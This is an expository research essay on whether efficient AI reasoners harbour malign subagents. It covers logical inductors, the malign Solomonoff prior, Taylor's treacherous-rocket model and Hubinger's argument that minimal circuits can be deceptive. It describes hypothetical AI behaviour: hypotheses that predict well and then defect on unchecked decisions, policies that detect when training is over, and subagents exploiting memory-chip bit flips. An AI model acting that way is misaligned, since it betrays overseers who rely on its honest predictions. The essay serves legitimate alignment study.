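The combined trader can never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which stays below a dollar. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, its share of the combined trades would make the combined gains unlimited, so none can. Suitable prices exist because traders must change their trades continuously as prices change, which lets Garrabrant and colleagues apply a fixed-point theorem. All this computation produces prices that come to follow patterns among statements, often well before the prover proves or disproves those statements.

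The traders do run in step 1, but step 4 probably uses most of the computation. The construction finds prices by trying one possible list after another. With only 50 statements and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^100 lists, and it may have to check each against 2^50 worlds, about 10^15. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and write that their algorithm doesn't use its resources efficiently. It has no way to choose which statements to work on, so nobody can direct it to a particular conjecture. They also prove that no computable function gives the number of days it will take for the price of a provable statement to settle close to 1. Such a function would let us decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory doesn't yet offer effective estimates of how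 much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, or upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do.

Traders needn't be clever. If a statement and its negation cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar, without knowing what the statement means. Garrabrant and colleagues recommend keeping traders small, so that each contributes one piece of knowledge and none has to predict the world. But the list contains *every* polynomial-time strategy, including any that has a capable reasoner inside it. Such a trader could be much more efficient than the inductor and could start trading with much more knowledge. The criterion lets it profit from that knowledge, but not forever.

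### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. Each hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward between 0 and 1. The agent must satisfy two conditions. First, its own estimates must not exceed, on average in the long run, the rewards it gets. Second, if a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promised ones.

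A bounded inductor can choose among its hypotheses by auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or all the money it has, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward the agent earns, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money and influence. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so even one that has gone broke can eventually bid again.

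For example, an agent of this kind learns how to bet on distant binary digits of π. If it can choose between a fixed payment and the value of a digit it can't predict, it learns to take the digit when the payment is below 1/2 and the payment when it is above 1/2.

Oesterheld and colleagues also work out almost exactly how much time this takes. If the hypotheses run in time of order *g*(*t*) at round *t*, the agent needs time of order *g*(*t*) · *q*(*t*), where *q* has to grow without limit but can grow as slowly as one likes. Time of order *g*(*t*) isn't enough, because some hypothesis could then compute the agent's own choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. Testing a hypothesis means choosing the option it recommends, so the agent would never test this one.

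This sounds far better than Levin search, but the agent now has to wait before it can use some hypotheses. It runs every active hypothesis in every round and limits computation by activating new ones slowly. Suppose it activates hypothesis number *k* at round 2^*k*. In round one million, only about 20 are active, so one that uses its full time allowance gets about a twentieth of the steps, and the efficiency gap is not enormous. But hypothesis number 40 isn't activated until about round one trillion, however good its advice is.

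The paper also casts doubt on the standard in Christiano's first premise. Oesterheld and colleagues write that a theory of how to make the best use of, say, ten hours of computing time on any given problem "cannot exist", and they call the hope for one naive. They require only that the agent learn to do well over a long series of decisions, so it can meet their standard even if it wastes a great deal along the way.

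### What more data can and can't rule out

Wentworth's objection to the malign prior rests on the guarantee that Solomonoff induction, with enough data, will match the best program in any computable world. He concluded that, in practice, one should give the inductor a lot of data before asking it for any output. He added that nobody can know how much is enough, because the guarantee contains a constant that no algorithm can compute.

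The guarantee also fails in some worlds, such as one that contains a copy of the inductor, uses the copy to compute the original's next prediction, and then does the opposite. That world isn't computable, because the inductor isn't, and other programs could outperform the inductor indefinitely. Wentworth suspected that a good general treatment of reasoners that are part of their own world would also eliminate malign hypotheses. Christiano didn't see how. He thought the problem would look the same if Solomonoff induction were replaced with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that consult the device itself.

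Christiano's main reply was about decisions that give no feedback. The mixture bound makes this precise, because it covers only predictions that are later tested against data. Suppose an honest program of 120 bits and a malign one of 100 bits have both predicted the first 10,000 observations perfectly. The malign program has 2^20 times the weight of the honest one, so if they are the only two left, the inductor assigns about 99.9999% probability to whatever the malign program predicts. If the malign program then makes a false prediction and the inductor observes the truth, the inductor loses 20 bits, drops the malign program and relies on the honest one from then on. But if the prediction was about an action that the agent then decided against, no observation follows, so the inductor records no loss and the weights don't change. The malign program can do the same thing again whenever a similar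 question comes up.

Christiano accepted that malign hypotheses aren't important if the agent gets feedback on every important decision and has time to recover from a catastrophe. Wentworth liked this framing but didn't think catastrophes were central. He thought the important question was whether anyone can tell which decision is correct, because then people can assemble training data that removes the malign hypotheses before anyone relies on the system. The reply in the thread was that people also have to find the right cases to train on. If nobody finds them in advance, they first come up when the system is in use, and the first mistake may be a catastrophe. In the example above, a single observed error adds only 20 bits to the inductor's loss, however much damage the error does.

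The commenters on Wyeth's post argued over the same gap in 2025. The one who had proposed cut-off induction thought its error bound was reason enough to trust it. A critic replied that such bounds are asymptotic or hold only on average, so they can't rule out an inner predictor with goals of its own. If the search first finds an inductor with a better prior than its own, it will stick with that inductor, which can then wait indefinitely before making a false prediction. The inductor might also make false predictions only about actions the agent is unlikely to take. The proposer pointed out that the bound covers the total expected error over all the data. The critic answered that inner predictors with goals also have very small total errors, so they stay well within the bound, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bound would exclude them.

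The proposer is right about what the bound covers, but it isn't enough, as the critic says. If the best honest program is 120 bits long and never makes a mistake, the inductor's total loss can't exceed 120 bits. A wrong prediction made with 99.9% confidence adds about 10 bits to that loss, so the bound allows about twelve such errors and doesn't limit which predictions they fall on. The proposer also conceded that real programs might do more than print predictions, and could try to exploit the hardware they run on.

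### Whether efficient inductors keep many hypotheses

Most of the designs above keep many hypotheses running. In another exchange with Kosoy, Christiano guessed that efficient algorithms will run just one hypothesis most of the time, and he compared the search for a neural network to a search for the single most probable hypothesis. If he is right, the agent uses nearly all of its steps after the search to run that hypothesis, which can't be much more efficient than the agent itself. Premise 3 then fails for the finished system, although the search may have wasted a lot of computation.

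An agent that runs only one hypothesis also loses a safeguard, because it can't notice when its hypotheses disagree and ask a person for help. In a discussion with Kosoy about a predictor that would do this, Christiano worried that the resources it needed would grow with the ratio between the prior weight of the malign hypotheses and that of the true one. He gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more, which would require more resources than any computer could supply.

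Kosoy replied that efficient algorithms probably don't run every hypothesis but can consider several plausible ones. She pointed to the malign hypothesis itself, an efficient algorithm that somehow takes account of both its own universe and the one it is attacking. Christiano asked whether anyone had an idea how to write such an algorithm. He also thought the malign hypothesis might have an easier task, since it only has to consider a short list of hypotheses, while the inductor has to cover a range wide enough to find them all.

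## Whether an agent can take over what a smarter hypothesis knows

Running a smarter hypothesis is an avoidable waste only if the agent could have used the resources the way the hypothesis does. This is the unstated fourth premise of Christiano's argument, and he assumes much the same thing in his later remark to Kosoy about directly learning the lessons other reasoners have learned. Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* tests the idea with a small model in which an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune.

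The agent, A, can think about rockets itself or simulate an alien civilisation, modelled as a single agent B, and ask it for a design. B may have good reason to supply a working design, but the design might also serve B's aims at A's expense, for instance by including robots programmed to pursue what B values. Taylor calls such a design treacherous.

She found it plausible that A would expect a better rocket from B than from its own thinking. She suggested that humans with enough computing power could be in a similar position if the easiest way for them to solve mathematical problems was to build an AI that didn't share their values. But A carries out all of B's computation, so why should it have to think about B thinking about rockets when it could use the same computation to think about rockets directly?

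### The rocket model

One way to write the model in symbols is to represent a design as a string of bits, X. S(X) is 1 if the rocket reaches Neptune and 0 otherwise, and T(X) is 1 if the design is treacherous and 0 otherwise. A's utility is 2S(X) − T(X), and B's is T(X). The 2 represents Taylor's assumption that A cares more about getting a successful rocket than about avoiding a treacherous one. Any number above 1 gives the same result.

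The model then runs in four steps:

1. A observes some logical facts, O_A, and B observes others, O_B.
2. B computes a message, M, intended for A.
3. A learns M by simulating B.
4. A chooses a design X.

Taylor picks a case in which A badly needs help. It uses a hash function, *h*, which scrambles any string so thoroughly that nobody knows how to recover the original from the result. A design X succeeds if *h*(X) starts with 100 zeros, and it is treacherous if the first bit of X is 1. A observes nothing useful. B observes the alphabetically first pair of successful strings, X₀ and X₁, where X₀ begins with 0 and X₁ begins with 1.

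A can check a design by computing *h* once, but finding one by trial and error takes about 2^100, or 10^30, attempts on average. At 10^18 attempts a second, that is about 40,000 years.

| Design that A builds | Success | Treachery | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guess of its own that begins with 0 | almost certainly 0 | 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₀ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

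B sends X₁. A computes *h*(X₁), sees the 100 zeros and builds the rocket, because a treacherous rocket that arrives is worth more to A than one that doesn't. A can't repair the design by changing its first bit to 0, because the hash of the altered string would almost certainly not start with 100 zeros.

A isn't fooled here, since it can see the first bit and knows what it is accepting. With a real design, A would probably know less about what it was accepting. A test flight may show whether a rocket works, but there may be no comparable test for whether its robots have other loyalties.

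The result also depends on how the agents make decisions. Taylor assumes causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act that will cause the best outcome from then on. Once X₁ has arrived, refusing it would only make A worse off. If A could commit beforehand to refusing treacherous designs, B would do better to send X₀, provided B gained something from any successful rocket. With the utilities in the table, B gains nothing from X₀ and has no reason to send it.

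### If A can see everything that B computes

If A can also observe O_B, it has both strings, so it builds X₀ and gets a utility of 2 whatever B says. A ignores B's message, so B can't use it to manipulate A. Taylor thought that A should in principle be able to learn every logical fact B knows, because A runs B. If so, premise 4 is true, and taking B's advice is a mistake.

In the model, however, B has its two strings without having to compute them. A civilisation would have to compute them using A's resources, and whether A could do as well depends on how B finds them.

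If B uses trial and error, it needs about 10^30 attempts to find X₀ and another 10^30 to find X₁. A could find an honest design in about 10^30 attempts by trying only strings that begin with 0. Simulating B would take twice the work and produce a worse rocket, so Christiano would be right to call it wasteful.

Now suppose B's scientists have discovered a weakness in *h* that lets them find a suitable string in 10^9 steps. B wants a treacherous design and has no reason to look for X₀. A could read every result in B's memory and still not find an honest design. A would have to understand the weakness and exploit it itself, which would probably take another 10^9 steps on strings that begin with 0. For premise 4 to hold in this case, A must be able to take over B's method, and a complete list of B's results might not be enough.

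### What a logical inductor learns from its traders

Logical inductors have some version of the same problem, according to *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*. Traders can know facts about computations before the inductor does, and at first the inductor can use these facts only through the trades, which play the role of B's message.

The delay appears in a simplified market with a new yes-or-no question each day. One trader, who has a thousandth of all the money, computes the answer, while the others give each answer a probability of 1/2. Each trader divides its money between the two answers in proportion to its probabilities, and the price of an answer is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their money. On the first day, the right answer costs 50.05 cents, even though a trader inside the inductor has already computed it.

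Each correct answer doubles the informed trader's money relative to everyone else's. After ten days it has about half the money, and the right answer to the next question costs about 75 cents. After twenty days the price is almost a dollar. Throughout, the inductor uses only the trader's bets and its record, so a trader that guessed right twenty times would have the same influence.

Taylor thought it might be possible to design an algorithm that updates on every logical fact any part of it computes, so that no subagent knows something the whole doesn't. She thought this could be impossible mainly because simulating agents with different values might be the most efficient way to reason about some facts unrelated to those agents, and there might be no way to update directly on the agents' thoughts.

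If an agent needed B's values to think about rockets as efficiently as B does, an agent with A's values could never quite match B. That would be an interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

### What it costs to extract the facts

A commenter on Taylor's post described a more ordinary case in which an agent might treat part of its own machinery as hostile. Suppose the agent's own method takes about 2^*n* steps on a problem of size *n*. It also has an algorithm, which it only partly understands, that approximates the answer in about *n*² steps but has a small, unknown bias. For *n* = 100, the agent's method takes about 10^30 steps and the algorithm about 10,000. The agent would be foolish not to use the algorithm, but it might reasonably presume that the bias works against the agent.

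One commenter found it weird that the approximation would contain logical facts that the agent didn't know. The commenter argued that the agent must have some reason to believe that the algorithm approximates the right answer, and that the same reason might let it learn those facts. The next commenter agreed that this was likely but added that learning the facts "might take similarly unreasonable time". Another participant suspected that one could probably extract the information, but that doing so would conflict with making the inductor efficient. This intuition was based on open questions such as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

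In the hash example, extraction could take fairly little computation. Say B runs for 10^9 steps, changes one bit of memory at each step and writes its designs as plain strings of 200 bits. Each changed bit belongs to at most 200 stretches of that length, so A could hash every stretch that ever appears with at most 2 × 10^11 checks, and would find X₀ if it was ever in B's memory.

This works because A can recognise a successful design. It fails if B encodes its strings, or if a fact has no quick check, such as that an engine will crack after three years in space. In both cases A has a complete record of B's computation, but it would have to work out what the record means, and nothing guarantees that this takes less work than studying engines. The argument about waste therefore requires that A can learn B's facts using fewer resources than it would save, which is a stronger claim than Taylor's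 observation that A could learn them in principle.

### Guarding against subagents

*Embedded Agency* observes that rational agents, as traditionally modeled, don't need to reason about their own parts. Taylor's first post came close to justifying this for ideal agents, which could absorb whatever their parts knew. By her second post, she thought even a maximally efficient agent would have to guard against its own parts.

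She also argued informally that at least one defence is compatible with maximal efficiency. Daemons that take over an agent have subagents of their own, so they also need defences, or their own daemons will take over. Unless the takeovers continue forever, some agent in the sequence has defences that work.

A commenter thought it relatively plausible that the takeovers never end. A sophisticated agent might accept them, since it would lose value when its own daemons overtook it but gain as much, on average, by overtaking others. If more complex agents also needed more resources to defend themselves, efficient agents would eventually serve a compromise among whatever values efficient daemons tend to have, and values like ours would not have a large share in it. The commenter considered this the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to fail.

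The resources needed for defence may multiply across levels of organisation, as in Taylor's example of a world where every level spends 10% more on security. The commenter thought this overhead, even if it grows with the logarithm of an agent's complexity, was unlikely to be large enough to be an unrecoverable problem today. But such growth would make it impossible to prove that a well-defended agent is slower than the best possible one by at most a fixed factor. If each level in Taylor's example has ten parts, a system a thousand times larger has three more levels, which raises the total by about a third (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). Each further thousandfold increase in size raises it by about a third again, so no fixed factor covers all sizes.

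An efficient agent may also fail to defend against some attacks by its subagents. Taylor imagines an agent that cares only about what happens in an idealised computer but runs on real hardware. On some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The agent would defend against everything a subagent could do in the idealised computer, but it would have no reason to prepare for this attack, which is impossible there.

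### The smallest circuit for a task

An agent faces all these difficulties when it has to find a better use for its resources. *Open question* avoids them by asking only whether a better use exists. Christiano doubted that the smallest circuit for a task could be a daemon, since one could make the daemon smaller by cutting out its reasoning about whether to predict well. He presents this as an easy version of Taylor's problem. The daemon does some real work to solve the task, so it already contains a circuit for that work. The smallest circuit must be at least as small as any circuit that could be extracted from the daemon to do the task, even by methods nobody could discover.

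In the rocket example, such a circuit would contain B's method for exploiting the weakness in *h* and a fixed instruction to look for strings that begin with 0. It could leave out everything B uses to decide how to treat A.

In the comments, Wei Dai described a kind of daemon that this reasoning doesn't remove. Suppose we want the smallest circuit that spreads its genes as well as humans did in their ancestral environment. A circuit that worked out every action from the goal of leaving descendants would need more reasoning than one that directly wanted tasty food and allies. The second circuit would be a daemon, because it would still want those things in environments where they no longer led to descendants.

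Christiano agreed, and distinguished two kinds of daemon. A downstream daemon does the task because that serves some further aim, such as survival. An upstream daemon pursues something that normally leads to success at the task, as eating well normally leads to more descendants. He said his argument plausibly applied only to downstream daemons. The malign hypotheses in the debate about Solomonoff induction are downstream, since they predict well in order to gain influence.

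Upstream daemons are a problem for premise 4 too. In Dai's example, the unwanted goals are part of what makes the circuit efficient. An agent that took over the circuit's abilities without its goals would have to replace the goals with extra reasoning, and so would need a larger circuit.

Some tasks also inherently require an agent. One commenter considered running any given program for a fixed number of steps and reporting each step. If the program simulates a person, the smallest circuit for the task has to simulate that person. Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude tasks like this or define "daemon" more carefully.

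### A small circuit that searches

Evan Hubinger's reply to Christiano, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), concerns circuits that learn. Hubinger calls a policy deceptive if it does well in training and then fails in new situations in a way that serves other goals. His argument assumes that there is a set of tasks for which the smallest successful circuit first searches for a policy and then runs it, and that on at least one of those tasks the search finds a deceptive policy. A typical task might be to classify an image using labelled examples supplied with it.

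The proof turns the set into a single task. Let V₁(π), …, Vₙ(π) be the rewards that a circuit π can expect on the *n* separate tasks, and let π* be the smallest circuit whose average reward reaches some required level. The combined task begins by picking one of the *n* tasks at random, and everything after that happens within the chosen task. The expected reward on the combined task is therefore

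V(π) = (V₁(π) + … + Vₙ(π)) / *n*,

which is the same average as before. So π* is also the smallest circuit that reaches the required level on the combined task. When the random choice lands on the bad task, π* finds a deceptive policy and runs it.

The smallest circuit can have this flaw because the fastest search need not find the fastest policy. Here are some invented numbers:

| Search method | Gates for the search | Gates for the policy it finds | Total |
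|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a short policy | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Looks for a fast policy | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,001,000 |

The first method gives a much smaller circuit, but its policy has 9,000 more gates than the task requires, and some of them could be used to work out whether training is over. Removing the extra gates would require the second method, which would make the whole circuit about a thousand times larger.

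The policy in the first row is also about 100 times as efficient as the circuit that finds and runs it, so it counts as much smarter than the circuit by the test in Christiano's argument. But if no smaller circuit can do the job, this circuit wastes nothing, even in hindsight. Premise 4 is false of this circuit because it can't do what the policy does without first finding the policy.

A commenter objected to the first assumption, arguing that the smallest circuit could have the right policy built in instead of searching for it. People use machine learning because they can't write down the direct solution, the commenter said, and if requiring speed removes unnecessary deception, it should also remove unnecessary search. Hubinger replied that built-in answers take more room as the number of tasks grows, while one learning algorithm can serve them all. With the numbers above, building in a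 separate 1,000-gate policy for each of 500 tasks takes 500,000 gates, which is fewer than searching takes. For 5,000 tasks, it takes 5 million. The commenter accepted that a plain table of answers would lose given enough tasks, but still expected good general shortcuts to beat learning.

This disagreement matters more than the proof. Another commenter pointed out that the proof doesn't depend on what "deceptive" means and would work for any property of a policy. It doesn't depend on the circuit searching either. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general than he had presented it, and said he included the details about search to make his assumptions plausible. So anyone who doubts that the best circuit would search, or that its search would ever find a deceptive policy, can accept the proof and still reject the conclusion.

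Later writers disagree. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* states the hopeful conjecture that, on tasks that don't require deception, the fastest program that reaches a given level of performance is not deceptive. The argument is that a deceptive program has to keep track of the intended goal as well as its own, and a strong enough penalty on computation might eliminate this extra work. The survey also gives Hubinger's reply that, with enough variety in the tasks, a preference for speed may also favour programs that learn. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues against Hubinger, whose proof it doesn't fully accept, and treats the number of steps a program runs for separately from the number of gates in a circuit.

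Christiano came to regard Hubinger's argument as a "reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question. He then asked whether the search for small circuits was itself at fault, or only the different search that the small circuit runs inside itself. If the outer search is safe, the inner one might be made safe in the same way. A person judging a circuit's forecast about the distant future can't check it directly, so their best evidence is how the circuit arrived at it. A judge who understands why a penalty on computation makes a search safer would trust the forecast more if the inner search had used the same penalty, and training on those judgements would push the circuit towards the safer search. This requires the safe search to be about as good as the unsafe one. Christiano called it totally unclear whether the approach could work when one search runs inside another, but he thought it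 plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't discourage people from trying.

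## Simulating an agent and reasoning about an agent

Kosoy's reply to Christiano depends on the difference between simulating an agent and reasoning about it. Simulating an agent means running its computation step by step to find out what it does, while reasoning about it means inferring something about what it does without running that computation.

Simulating an agent requires its complete program, its initial memory and everything it will observe during the run. The simulation takes about as many steps as the agent does, usually multiplied by some overhead because the simulator has to translate each of the agent's steps into steps of its own. The simulation produces the agent's decision and every intermediate state leading to it.

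Reasoning about an agent can start from almost any information, such as the program's text, a list of past decisions or a description of the agent's goals. The work it takes has no fixed relation to the agent's running time. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, one at a time. A simulator performs a million additions. Someone who knows that the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gets the same total in three operations. But reasoning can also take much longer than running the program. Proving that a short program never crashes may take a mathematician weeks, even if the program finishes in a millisecond.

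Errors in a simulation's inputs limit its accuracy. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives weather forecasts as an example. Small measurement errors grow exponentially, so after about 10 days a simulation of the atmosphere is less accurate than the historical average for the place. The same problem arises in simulating an agent whose choices depend on small details. Simulating the agent step by step from slightly wrong inputs may give a precise but wrong answer, while a record of how it usually behaves is still useful.

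*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no reasoner inside a program can simulate someone who literally uses the Solomonoff prior, because the prior is uncomputable. One can still prove things about such an inductor, including the limit on its log loss.

### Methods between a full run and a proof

Suppose a chess program spends 10^12 steps on each move. The table shows five ways to learn something about its play, and the step counts are invented.

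| Method | What it needs | Work | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full emulation | The program, the position and any random numbers the program draws | 10^12 steps or more | The exact move and every line of play the program considered |
| Coarse model | A simplified version that looks fewer moves ahead | 10^9 steps | A likely move, which may be wrong |
| Statistics over similar agents | Records of games by similar programs | A few steps, once someone has collected the games | How often such programs choose a particular opening |
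| Inference from aims and competence | The fact that the program tries to win, and how strong it is | A few steps | The likely result, but not the moves |
| Proof | The program's text and the rules of chess | Anything from a few steps to more than anyone can afford | A fact about every possible game, such as that the program never makes an illegal move |

Running the coarse model is still a simulation, but of a simpler program than the agent. The model tends to mispredict the full program where the full program is better, because the extra search is meant to find moves that a shallower search misses. The method works better if the reasoner also infers from the full program's competence that, when the model finds a good move, the full program will probably play that move or a better one.

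A proof is the only method in the table that gives certainty about positions nobody has examined. It doesn't have to trace the program's search. If the program checks each move just before playing it, and resigns if the move is illegal, a short proof about that check shows that the program will never play an illegal move, however complicated its search is.

### When detailed reasoning becomes simulation

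A reader of *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, asked whether one could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all its calculations by hand. This would be simulation by the definition above, because the person would carry out the same steps as the computer. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working without rest at one position a minute would need about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations. A proof that lists the contents of the machine's memory after every step is also a simulation.

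A reasoner that skips some of the steps is harder to classify. A reasonable test is whether someone could read off the agent's intermediate states, in order, from the reasoner's notes. Someone who used the formula for the sum has no running totals in their notes, so they didn't simulate the program. The test doesn't depend on how exact the answer is. If a strong chess program has only one move that gives checkmate, a beginner who spots it can predict the program's move exactly, without reproducing any of its search.

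Many cases will mix simulation and reasoning. Suppose a program has a hundred parts, and the reasoner knows enough about ninety of them to replace each with a formula but has to simulate the other ten. If those ten take 1% of the program's time, the reasoner saves nearly all the work, but if they take 99%, it saves almost nothing. So Christiano's premise that the hypothesis runs on part of the agent's resources can be partly true, and the number of steps saved matters more to his argument than whether we call the method simulation or reasoning.

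Philosophers of mind have a similar disagreement about how people understand one another. According to theory-theory, people apply a mostly unconscious theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. According to simulation theory, which Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s, people imagine themselves in the other person's situation and see what they would decide. Daniel Dennett objected that simulation collapses into theory, since someone pretending to be a suspension bridge in a high wind can only work out what will happen from what they know about bridges. Goldman answered that pretending needs no such theory when the two minds work alike, because people can feed pretend beliefs into their own decision-making and see what it produces. Theory can also collapse into simulation, because if the unconscious theory has a part for every part of the process it describes,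 applying it amounts to running the process. Goldman's answer helps less with an agent much smarter than the reasoner, because the reasoner lacks the decision-making process it would need to run.

### Predicting a stronger chess player

Chess players have Elo ratings, which summarise their past results. If a player is rated *D* points above their opponent, their expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

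where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. For a lead of 400 points this is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about nine points in ten games. The calculation uses nothing about chess except who has beaten whom.

A forecaster can know almost nothing about the stronger player's individual moves and still be confident about how the game will end. In a position with 20 legal moves, a forecaster with no idea which one the stronger player will choose gives each a probability of 5%. The log loss is about 4.3 bits a move, or 173 bits over 40 such moves. If we ignore draws and treat 0.91 as the stronger player's chance of winning, the forecast of the result loses only 0.14 bits when that player wins.

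Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes this state of mind. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than a human's. His editor rejected it and told him that nobody else could write it either. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play just as well by making those moves. Its programmers therefore couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win and was good at winning.

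The same reasoning applies when a hypothesis is smarter than an agent because it does the agent's task in fewer steps. If the agent could infer *all* the hypothesis's answers in fewer steps than the hypothesis takes, it could give those answers as its own, and the hypothesis would no longer be smarter. The agent can use fewer steps than the hypothesis only if it accepts a weaker result, such as answers to only some of the questions or less precise answers to all of them.

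Yudkowsky uses an imaginary player, RandomBlue, to show that a forecast of the result can contain information that a forecast of the moves leaves out. Someone gives their probabilities for Deep Blue's next move in each position, and RandomBlue chooses its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The person therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move. But if they gave each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, RandomBlue moves completely at random, and they should expect to beat it easily. When Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, they conclude that it has probably seen something they missed, and expect to do worse than they had thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue makes them expect to win sooner.

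This combination would be impossible for an ideal reasoner. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its successive moves, so two players with the same move probabilities in every position have the same chance of winning. A person can't work through all the possible games, so they can't reconcile their beliefs about the moves with what they know about the result from Deep Blue's aim and record.

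The inference fails if it assumes the wrong aim. Ratings come from games in which both players were presumably trying to win, so the 0.91 figure doesn't apply to a player who has been paid to lose. An observer can sometimes infer competence without knowing an agent's final aim. In an example from Arbital, someone finds a huge alien machine. Superconducting cables in it would suggest that the builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if nobody could tell what they wanted it for.

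However, an agent's unpredictability doesn't prove that it is smarter. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an agent might surprise people because it searches options they find hard to consider, even if it is less competent than they are overall. And in a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, a person who knows the best play can predict a perfect opponent well, because more intelligence wouldn't improve on that play.

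An agent that designs a successor smarter than itself has to approve it without knowing exactly what it will do. The designer therefore has to rely on reasoning that covers every action the successor might take, such as a proof that a chess program makes only legal moves.

### Believing a result before the computation ends

Ratings depend on finished games. Logical inductors can learn to predict computations that will take far longer than the inductor has been running. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a program, prg, that takes a whole number *n* and always prints 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers every *n* at once. Running the program on a particular *n* proves the claim for that *n*, but the run, which ends on day *f*(*n*), takes longer as *n* grows.

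Let φₙ be the statement that prg(*n*) is 0, 1 or 2, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be the price the inductor gives this statement on day *n*. According to the theorem, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as *n* grows. This holds however fast *f* grows, as long as every φₙ is provable and some program can write out the *n*th statement in time polynomial in *n*.

The proof imagines that the price drops below 1 − ε again and again. A trader could then buy one share at the low price, wait for the run to end, collect a dollar and repeat. It would gain at least ε each time and never risk more than a dollar, so its profits would have no limit. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor in this way, so the price must eventually stop dropping that low. (The actual proof uses a trader whose trades vary smoothly with the price.)

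If *f*(*n*) = 2^*n*, the run of prg(40) ends on day 2^40, about three billion years after the start. An inductor that has learnt the pattern will give φ₄₀ a high price by day 40. But by then only the first five runs have ended, since 2^5 = 32 and 2^6 = 64. By day one million, 19 have ended. The theorem puts no bound on how many examples the inductor needs, so day N may come after day 40, or after day one trillion. It also guarantees nothing about a single question outside such a sequence, such as what one civilisation will do on one occasion.

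Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved claims from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In their account, after checking enough of these claims, Hardy began to trust the ones he couldn't prove. An inductor could learn to trust a reliable but mysterious reasoner in the same way, but the trust would rest on the claims it had been able to check.

When no efficient method could find a pattern in the exact answers, the inductor learns the right frequency. If no efficient method can predict very late digits of π, it comes to give each about a 10% chance of being a 7. It can also learn, long before it could run a family of programs, that they will all eventually stop. If a family of programs never stops but this is impossible to prove, it still learns not to expect them to stop within any time limit a program could calculate.

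The inductor can also reason about a smarter version of itself, namely its later self, which will have worked out more logic. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its current price for a statement comes to match the price it expects to give later. Roughly, if it learns that its later price for a statement will be at least 95%, its current price is at least 95% too, even though it can't yet do the calculations behind the later price. This is a precise example of accepting a smarter reasoner's conclusion without simulating the reasoner. It works because the later prices must also resist exploitation by the traders, whereas a hypothesis with aims of its own may have a reason to give a false answer.

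### Estimating an average without running anything

Logical inductors are too slow to use, but recent work on neural networks lets us compare the computation needed to reason about a network with the computation needed to run it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. Christiano is one of the paper's two senior authors.

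An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a function that usually replaces negative numbers with 0. The inputs in this problem are random numbers from a bell curve. People usually estimate the average output by running the network on many such inputs and averaging the outputs.

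A single unit's average output can be calculated without running the unit. Suppose its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative numbers with 0. Calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate made by averaging the unit's outputs on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

Wu and colleagues extend this calculation through the whole network. They describe the numbers entering a layer by their means and by how much they vary together. For greater precision, they add statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the numbers depart from a bell curve. They use these statistics and the weights to approximate the same statistics for the next layer, repeating this until they reach the output.

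They prove that their best method reaches a given error about *n* times faster than sampling for networks *n* units wide with a fixed number of layers. The proof assumes that *n* is large, the required error is small and the simple functions are polynomials. In tests on networks 256 units wide, the squared error for the same amount of computation was about 1,000 times smaller than with sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

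The method is particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. In 5,695 runs, sampling will usually miss an event that happens once in 570,000 runs, so it estimates the probability as 0. With the same amount of computation, the method estimated probabilities of about that size with an error under 30%.

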